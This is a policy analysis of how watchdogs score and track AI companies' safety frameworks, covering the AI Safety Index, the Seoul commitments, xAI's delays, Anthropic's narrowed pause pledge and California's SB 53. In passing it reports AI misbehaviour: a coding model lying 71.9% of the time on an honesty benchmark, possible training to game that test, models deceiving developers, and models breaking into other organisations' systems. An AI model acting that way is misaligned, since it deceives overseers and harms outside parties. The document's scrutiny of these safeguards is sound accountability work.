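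Companies in different countries are also hard to compare. Chinese companies make few voluntary promises, in part because they expect the state to issue rules. To avoid marking them down for this, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud therefore got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

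The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The July edition judged OpenAI on GPT-5.5, and Gray Swan was soon testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How far the graders agree

Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent, and call this substantial agreement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible answers and about half of the points awarded, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which seems right, but the scorers disagreed this often even though their method left less room for judgment than the others.

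Stelling and colleagues had two researchers assign the initial scores, each for different criteria, and two others check them for consistency. They don't report a rate of agreement. They concede that the line between a "partially" and a "moderately" addressed criterion isn't always sharp, so they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores so that readers can identify exactly where they disagree.

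The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades behind its Index confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C for a domain means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. The institute's summaries of the reviewers' comments show some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers said there wasn't much to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that there had been no reports of retaliation. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters most and treating every company consistently. Confidentiality presumably makes it easier for academics to give a failing grade to a company that may fund their field or hire their students, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

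If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one who raised a company's grade there by a full letter would add only about 0.02 to its overall score. That is enough to change the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but no other pair is nearly as close. One eccentric reviewer is therefore fairly unlikely to change the ranking, but it is less clear that a different panel of seven would have reached the same view.

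### What one letter hides

xAI and Mistral both got an F for current harms, for very different reasons. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual abuse material involving children on a large scale. Mistral's models had done badly on safety benchmarks. A company deciding which of the two to buy from, or a prosecutor deciding which to investigate, would learn nothing useful from the letter.

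Anthropic's B- in the same domain was the best of the nine. The reviewers liked its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance, but criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction in the company with the best grades having to answer such questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, and that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. It isn't known how much this affected the B-, and reviewers may have weighed it differently against the benchmarks.

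An average can also let a largely unrelated strength offset a serious weakness. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. Publishing the instructions a company gives its chatbot is useful, but it doesn't compensate for having no credible plan to control a much more powerful system.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes all six domain grades, a summary of the reviewers' comments and more than eighty pages of evidence, which show the distinctions that the overall grade leaves out. But most people who come across the Index in a headline won't read this material, and a scorecard gets much of its influence from headlines.

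### Graders with positions of their own

One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute explains that signing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint, and that the survey adds to what is publicly known.

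Scoring companies on whether they answer the survey is easy to defend, since answering is a way of sharing information. Scoring them on whether they sign the statement is not easy to defend, because a company that openly opposes a ban has shared its view as fully as one that signs. That indicator measures agreement with the institute. A third indicator, on how companies respond to proposed safety laws, raises a similar problem. A watchdog should report when a company lobbies against a law while claiming to support safety, but people who care about safety can also think a particular law is bad.

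Several of the reviewers have public positions too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the evidence for the Index lists which company leaders signed it. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, he calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, presumably meaning financial ties. It would be hard to find seven experts on AI risk who have no opinions about it, and the companies' own experts have opinions as well.

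The effect on the ranking seems to be small. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed the superintelligence statement, and it got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, where nobody had signed. Leaving out information sharing and averaging the remaining letters keeps the nine companies in the same order as with all six domains. So does leaving out existential safety, the domain a sceptic about extreme risks would most want to remove. The institute's views affect how badly the whole industry appears to be doing much more than they affect which company comes first.

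SaferAI had a more direct interest in one of its results. It had helped to write G42's safety framework, which then came third of the twelve, ahead of Meta's, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check the reasons for each of G42's scores. The scores may be entirely fair, because a company helped by people who know the criteria is likely to meet them. But G42 may simply have learned how to write a framework that scores well, and only its later conduct could show whether it also manages risk better.

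## Tracking the Seoul commitments

A tracker has a narrower purpose than a scorecard. It records whether each company has done a particular thing it promised, and by when. One sentence of the Seoul commitments is well suited to this. In May 2024 the sixteen signatories undertook to follow the commitments and to show how they had done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025.

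The full text, which AGORA reproduces, also sets out what a framework should contain. A company has to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, give specific examples and describe the safeguards that will keep a model below them. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

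Publication is the only one of these promises with a deadline. Without one, a company that promised to be open about its safety tests and then published nothing could always say that the results were on their way. A watchdog, like anyone else, can also check whether a document is on a company's website without the company's cooperation. All sixteen companies had the same deadline, the first day of an international summit, which gave journalists a reason to write about the ones that missed it.

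Trackers also have to decide what counts as a framework. In the one it published shortly before the summit, Meta promises protection against hackers only as far as is "commercially practicable". Google revised its framework at about the same time and warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A tracker that recorded only whether a company had published a framework would show that both had kept their Seoul commitment.

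### The grades of February 2025

The Midas Project, an American watchdog founded in early 2024, put its Seoul Tracker online on the day of the deadline. The tracker divides the promise into five components and gives each company a letter grade. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

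If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six presumably fulfilled them all, yet none of them got higher than a B-. The grades therefore measured the quality of the frameworks as well as compliance. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic some credit for addressing risks that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

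The tracker had asked readers not to take its grades too seriously, and to treat them as one person's opinion of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. The press release gave the grades without that warning. The warning was sensible, because another grader could easily have given Anthropic a C or an A-. The count of companies that published nothing is much more reliable, since anyone can repeat it.

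METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks without grading them. Four more companies joined the commitments three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the number of signatories to twenty (MLex, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published that December, reports that twelve of the twenty had a framework.

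| | Had published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not honoured the promise, among them all three Chinese signatories. IBM is a borderline case, because it had published a summary of its existing AI governance (METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The commitments cover only "frontier" models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Several of the eight have never had such a model, and some might argue that they had nothing to report, but they had still promised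 to publish a framework.

Ten months after the deadline, six of the original signatories had never produced a framework, and publicity had not led them to produce one. All the other original signatories had frameworks. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, still had none in July 2026. In March 2026, The Midas Project still introduced the tracker on its homepage by saying that the deadline "has now arrived", and still gave the number of signatories as sixteen.

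### xAI and its own deadline

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the summit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project's newsletter, describes it as largely placeholders. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development" and didn't explain how the company would reduce the risks it found, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. So it did not cover the models that people were using.

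xAI said it would publish a revised version of its draft within three months, by 10 May, but the day passed without any announcement. The Midas Project noticed, and *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported it on 13 May. The story was simple to write because xAI had set the deadline itself, so nobody had to argue about whether the draft was good enough or whether a draft satisfied the Seoul commitments at all. xAI does not seem to have explained the delay.

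xAI (2025) dated its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August. That was more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the Paris summit. In the introduction, it promised to outline thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk.

The framework's publication is hard to credit to The Midas Project, because other events between May and August could also have prompted it. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's warnings about AI. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. California's legislature was also considering SB 53, which the governor signed at the end of September. xAI had also already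 told the public that a final version was coming.

The publicity in May wasn't enough to get a quick result. A company that was only embarrassed about a missing document could have published one within weeks. The Midas Project probably made the promise harder to forget, and later critics and a likely law added pressure, but nothing xAI has published shows which of these mattered to it. Measuring the tracker's effect would require knowing what xAI's managers were planning on 9 May.

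The delay also let xAI see how Grok 4 performed before settling on its limits, because the final framework came out after the model. The final version dropped the draft's cyber limits, which Grok 4 had exceeded. That may have been a coincidence, but a company that sets its limits after testing a model can always choose ones the model stays within, and a tracker that records only the publication date will count the result as a success.

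xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, with one that it said complied with the new law. xAI (2026) then issued another version, effective 30 June. It had taken six months from the Seoul deadline to produce its first complete framework, but once there was a law to comply with, it had one ready in time.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google already had a framework when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, in March 2025. But it released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, told Fortune that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again in 2024, when it pledged to follow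 a code of conduct adopted by the G7.

The Seoul wording is looser. Signatories promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They set no deadline for doing this or for explaining what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks. Google had labelled the March release experimental, so it could argue that the finished product and its paperwork were still to come. The argument is weak, because people were already using the model and the risks don't depend on the label. But nobody could show from the text that Google was late, as they could with xAI.

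Fortune had also asked Google whether it had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute to test. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, but it did not answer the question about this one in its statement.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) reports that safety documentation followed about a month after the release. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, was not satisfied and held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August its British branch, PauseAI UK (2025), published an open letter accusing the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Sixty parliamentarians from several parties signed the letter, which was addressed to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories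 included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights (TIME). They asked Google to clarify its commitment.

The letter came out four months after the documentation, so it can't have prompted Google to publish. The press coverage in April may have hastened publication. Google had a fairly good record of disclosure and would probably have published something eventually, but it is harder to say whether it would have done so as soon without the coverage.

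The letter may have led Google DeepMind to answer Fortune's question. Around the time the letter appeared, the company confirmed to TIME that it had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before the release. It had declined to tell a reporter this in April. It may have been more willing in August because 60 legislators had signed the letter, or because TIME asked better questions. Either way, the public learned something it could not have found on a website, which a tracker does not usually achieve.

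It seems slightly unfair that Google received so much attention, since xAI had released Grok 4 with no safety report and Mistral still had no framework. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so British parliamentarians could reasonably expect it to listen to them. PauseAI chose the company its signatories were most likely to influence, which isn't always the one that behaves worst.

### Adopting a framework and following it

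A company adopts a framework when it publishes one and says it applies. To follow it, the company has to test its models when the framework requires, report the results honestly to whoever makes the decisions, add safeguards where a model crosses a threshold, and hold the model back if the safeguards aren't good enough. Almost all of this happens in private. An outsider who reads that a company tested a model and found it safe doesn't know how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, or whether anyone would have delayed the release if they had found some. ICoCA's certificates have a similar gap, since they cover a security company's policies better than its guards' conduct, but ICoCA can send someone to check that conduct.

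Sometimes a company publishes enough to reveal its own breach. xAI's August framework clearly ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Gallagher points out that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week California's governor signed SB 53.

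xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Honesty in conversation may well matter less in a programming tool. But Gallagher argues that the limit was meant to guard against losing control of a model, and that this risk is, if anything, greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. A company that wants an exception for coding models can also write one into its framework before it releases such a model.

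A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this its honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it is the rate of lying. xAI may have made the model more honest because its framework required it to, or it may have trained the model to do well on that particular test. We can't tell which from the score.

Watchdogs could catch xAI only because it had published a numerical threshold and a score to compare with it. A company whose framework promises to keep risks "acceptable" can't be caught this way. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them, and the attention xAI received gives other companies a reason to stay vague. Watchdogs can reduce the problem by giving credit for precise thresholds, as SaferAI does, but the harm from a headline about a broken promise probably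 outweighs the benefit of a few extra points.

Google's framework requires new tests whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When The Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations and that the results supported releasing Deep Think.

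Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that people had therefore used it for seven days before Google published any evaluation of it. The inference is plausible but not proven. The Midas Project could establish what was public and when, but not what Google had tested, so even if the inference is right, Google may have done every test its framework requires and only published the results late.

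Independent auditors could find out more if companies gave them access. Gallagher doubts that this would be enough, since a company that writes its own standard can write one that is easy to pass. She compares this to American accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that a company's auditor applies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom she cites, thinks AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards into law now. They may both be right, because an accounting-style board could revise its rules more often than a legislature, but no such board exists for AI.

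### Keeping trackers up to date

xAI issued four versions of its framework in under seventeen months. A tracker that covers twenty companies has to find each new version, compare it with the last and decide whether the changes matter, and then check each new model against whichever version applied on the day of its release. The companies have lawyers and policy staff to write these documents, while most of the people who take part in The Midas Project's campaigns are unpaid volunteers.

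Zach Stein-Perlman ran two of the best-known trackers by himself. On AI Lab Watch he rated companies on their safety practices, and on AI Safety Claims he examined whether companies' test results supported their claims about model safety. He last updated both in September 2025. AI Safety Claims was especially hard to replace because it required someone to read long technical reports and judge whether the experiments were sound. A reporter can check a missed deadline in an afternoon, but few people can evaluate these reports, and companies release new models every few weeks.

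METR's list is easier to maintain because it shows only which companies have a framework and when they last changed it. The Midas Project has started a second tracker, Watchtower, which records changes to companies' policies and breaches of them. Recording changes is more useful than a one-off grade now that most large developers have a framework and keep rewriting it.

An abandoned tracker can mislead people because a grade looks equally authoritative whether it is a week or a year old. An old grade can be too harsh on a company that has since improved or too generous to one that has since weakened its promises. In July 2026 the outside reviewers for the AI Safety Index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*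 (2026)). Anthropic's B-, the best grade of February 2025, was for a policy that still contained such a commitment.

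## Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026 it publicly replaced that promise with a much narrower one in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect, and the policy ends with a log of earlier changes. The watchdogs that caught xAI breaking its framework could compare a test score with a published limit, but here they had no breach to report and had to argue that the new promise was worse than the old one.

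### The wording before and after

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The pause did not depend on what other companies did, although Anthropic had warned that it might revise the policy if they made no similar promises.

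Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include that, before going ahead with a model, developers make a strong argument that it won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the cases in which it will still delay a "highly capable" model. In February, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

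| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row is probably closest to the industry today, with several companies only months apart and at least one of them careless. It is also the case in which Anthropic would lose the most by stopping.

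Anthropic decides for itself which row applies and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. A watchdog could hardly ever show that the company had broken this promise, because doing so would require knowing what Anthropic's rivals are about to release and how well they have protected it.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of "highly capable". It revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two alternative tests. A model passes the first if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It passes the second if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In the autumn METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according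 to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). But the second test concerns the pace at which AI's overall abilities grow, which may not double when the pace of development does, so the news report doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

Some of Anthropic's new commitments are easier to check. It promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can notice a late one. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer who has no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism of the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway, it has to explain that reasoning. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic also needs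 explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the board. These commitments improve disclosure, but they require Anthropic only to explain a decision that the old policy would have forbidden.

Anthropic's board can approve further changes after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish them before the day they take effect. The security companies in ICoCA cannot loosen their code on their own, because an amendment needs two-thirds of the civil society votes as well as two-thirds of the companies' votes.

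### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one may not reduce it. If careful companies stopped while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider that competition had grown and that effective regulation was lacking. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn.

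The argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers without making anyone safer. But every developer can use the same argument, since each can believe it is more careful than the others. The argument also leaves out how a pause might affect everyone else. If the company with the best safety reputation stopped work because it thought its next model was too dangerous, legislators would surely ask its rivals why they were continuing. Anthropic also had strong competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise.

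The press mostly reported a retreat. The Wall Street Journal said in its headline that Anthropic was dialling back its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the company closely, thought this was oversimplified but not wrong. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who believed that Anthropic had broken its word, and some who concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, was less surprised, and says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

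Anthropic's written policy always allowed revisions, so changing the pause commitment did not violate it. But some outsiders say employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and a promise binds a company to little if the company can withdraw it before it applies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

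OpenAI, Google and Meta made their safeguards conditional before Anthropic did. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than that developer. Google's warning about rivals' protocols and Meta's "commercially practicable" clause, which concerns cost rather than rivals, both dated from February 2025. Anthropic therefore kept an unconditional promise for about a year longer than OpenAI or Google, which gives some support to its complaint that others had not followed its example.

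In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute told Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back" and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but it didn't ask OpenAI or Meta to restore their pledges in its main recommendations to them. That omission is odd if the retreat has damaged the whole industry.

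The revision also had little visible effect on Anthropic's grades. Its overall grade did not change from the previous edition, and its grade for safety frameworks was the highest of the nine. The reviewers graded the framework as it stood, and a weakened policy can still be better than the alternatives. But a reader who looked only at the grades would not have known about the revision.

Anthropic did not restore the commitment. Version 3.4 kept the conditions about competitors, but it took effect on 8 July, too soon for the Index to have influenced it. The institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all recently said they could support a slowdown or pause in principle. Each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to stop before the others.

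Critics got a quicker result in October on a different matter, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The head of its federal affairs team said that the text was a translation of existing proposals and did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

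Changing a draft bill costs very little, and Anthropic needed legislators' trust. Restoring the pause commitment could someday cost the company months of revenue, and the institute had no audience like the legislators to take its demand to.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, appealed to investors and the public. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". At least 80 people initially signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The Center later counted more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

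The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Some signed for opposite reasons. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026) explains in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon fears Anthropic will use safety rules to lock out competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of those competitors. Such a broad coalition attracts attention, but its members would have struggled to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement makes no specific request of investors.

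Leaders of several watchdogs also signed the statement, including the founder of The Midas Project, leaders of PauseAI and the two heads of the Future of Life Institute. So did David Krueger, one of the Index's seven reviewers. Giving a company the best grade is consistent with calling it unsafe, since the best grade was a C+. But Anthropic's managers may wonder what they gain from ranking first if the people who award the top place then sign a statement against them.

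Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges that the Center for AI Safety made alongside the statement.

The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as an advantage. Its filing with the American financial regulator does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next (Mint). This doesn't break a promise, and the filing also has 93 pages on risks, but it is fair to ask why the company is speeding up something it considers so dangerous.

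The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its policy in February, is correct. But the statement says Anthropic did so "quietly", which is wrong about the most important change, because the company announced it and large newspapers covered it. The word implies concealment and denies Anthropic the credit it deserves for publishing the revision.

The third charge is that the company lobbied against strong AI laws. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) describes a more mixed record. Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53. The Center for AI Safety thinks Anthropic supports only rules it already meets, and accuses it of arguing in private for federal law to override state law. Outsiders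 can't easily check what a company says in private, although the leaked draft shows they sometimes find out.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The company had answered similar criticism in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson said at the time that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the company should have kept its promise to pause.

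### What the share offering shows

The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. By the end of the first day of trading, its market value was $1.75 trillion. The statement clearly didn't deter enough investors to harm the sale, but the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the statement.

The statement came too late to be a good test. Anthropic had first proposed $70 to $78 a share and was already considering up to $85 on the day the statement appeared (ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026)). Large investors had probably decided how much to buy by then. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the statement, or how many buyers had read it.

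Investors could also have believed all of it and bought the shares anyway, since any one investor who declined would have barely changed the risk and would have missed the profit. Some may have liked the revised policy, because a company with no obligation to pause is less likely to interrupt its sales. The record offering is therefore not evidence that investors thought Anthropic was safe.

Anthropic's new public shareholders may matter more, because they can sue the company for misleading them. At the opening bell its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Los Angeles Times). He did not mention competitors, so his promise, taken literally, is stronger than the written policy. A watchdog can now ask Anthropic which of the two it means, though a court might well find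 such a remark too general to enforce.

Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The critics may have influenced him, but so may incidents since July in which several companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had also held back a model, and both companies cited their own decisions while calling for stricter rules (Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Anthropic slowed down although no promise clearly required it to, so it could presumably also have shortened the delay without breaking one.

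### Should watchdogs punish a revision?

Punishing a company for weakening its promises may lead other companies to promise less, but if watchdogs don't punish it, a company can escape any promise by rewriting it before breaking it.

The case for punishing Anthropic starts with what it gained from the pause commitment, which for more than two years helped it attract staff and investors and be taken seriously by governments. These groups valued the promise because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became hard. Anthropic withdrew it before that happened, so it benefited from the promise without ever having to keep it under pressure. If Anthropic faces no penalty, a rival has no reason to believe the next promise, or to make a demanding one of its own.

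Conditional promises also have a weakness when several companies make them. Suppose two companies adopt Anthropic's new terms, both have poor safeguards and neither is ahead. The terms allow each to continue because the other is unsafe, so neither breaks its promise. If both already had strong safeguards, the terms would help to preserve them by requiring each company to keep up with the other, but they do nothing to make companies with poor safeguards improve.

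Those who would tolerate revisions can point out that Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when nobody knew much about managing these risks, and later found its lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid. A company that discovers it won't keep a promise should say so, because regulators and customers who rely on the old text will otherwise make bad decisions. Anthropic may also be right that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. If so, critics who press it to restore the promise are pushing it to do the wrong thing.

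There is also a problem of fairness, because Mistral has never published a safety framework and has not faced a similar denunciation by a thousand people on the eve of a share sale. The statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That reason is defensible, but a company deciding whether to publish its first ambitious policy could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to.

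On balance, the critics were right to object, because the new promise no longer covers the situation that matters most. Anthropic should lose the credit it got for the old promise, but the penalty should be smaller than for a secret breach or for never promising anything. Scorecards could apply this penalty by listing withdrawn commitments beside the current grade. In September, seven months after the revision, City AM still described the policy as setting out when to slow development, without mentioning the conditions.

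Watchdogs could also ask for advance notice of changes. SB 53 makes large developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but they can do so after the changes take effect. If a company had to announce a weaker promise six months in advance, its employees, customers and regulators could object while the old one still applied. Companies would also find it harder to drop a promise just as it was about to delay a product. They could still correct a mistaken policy, though an urgent correction would need an exception.

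## Complaints against OpenAI under California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own frameworks, and watchdogs can now report breaches to a public official. Anthropic could narrow its pause commitment without breaking any law, but California's attorney general could have sued if the company had kept the commitment in its framework and ignored it. The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

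### How a framework becomes a duty

SB 53 applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it uses outside assessors.

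The law doesn't set the company's thresholds or safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But the words "comply with" make whatever the company promises a legal duty.

Two other rules help outsiders check whether the company follows its framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under the framework, with their results. It also must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows the framework. The second rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this exemption doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its framework can still break the law, though the penalty would presumably be smaller.

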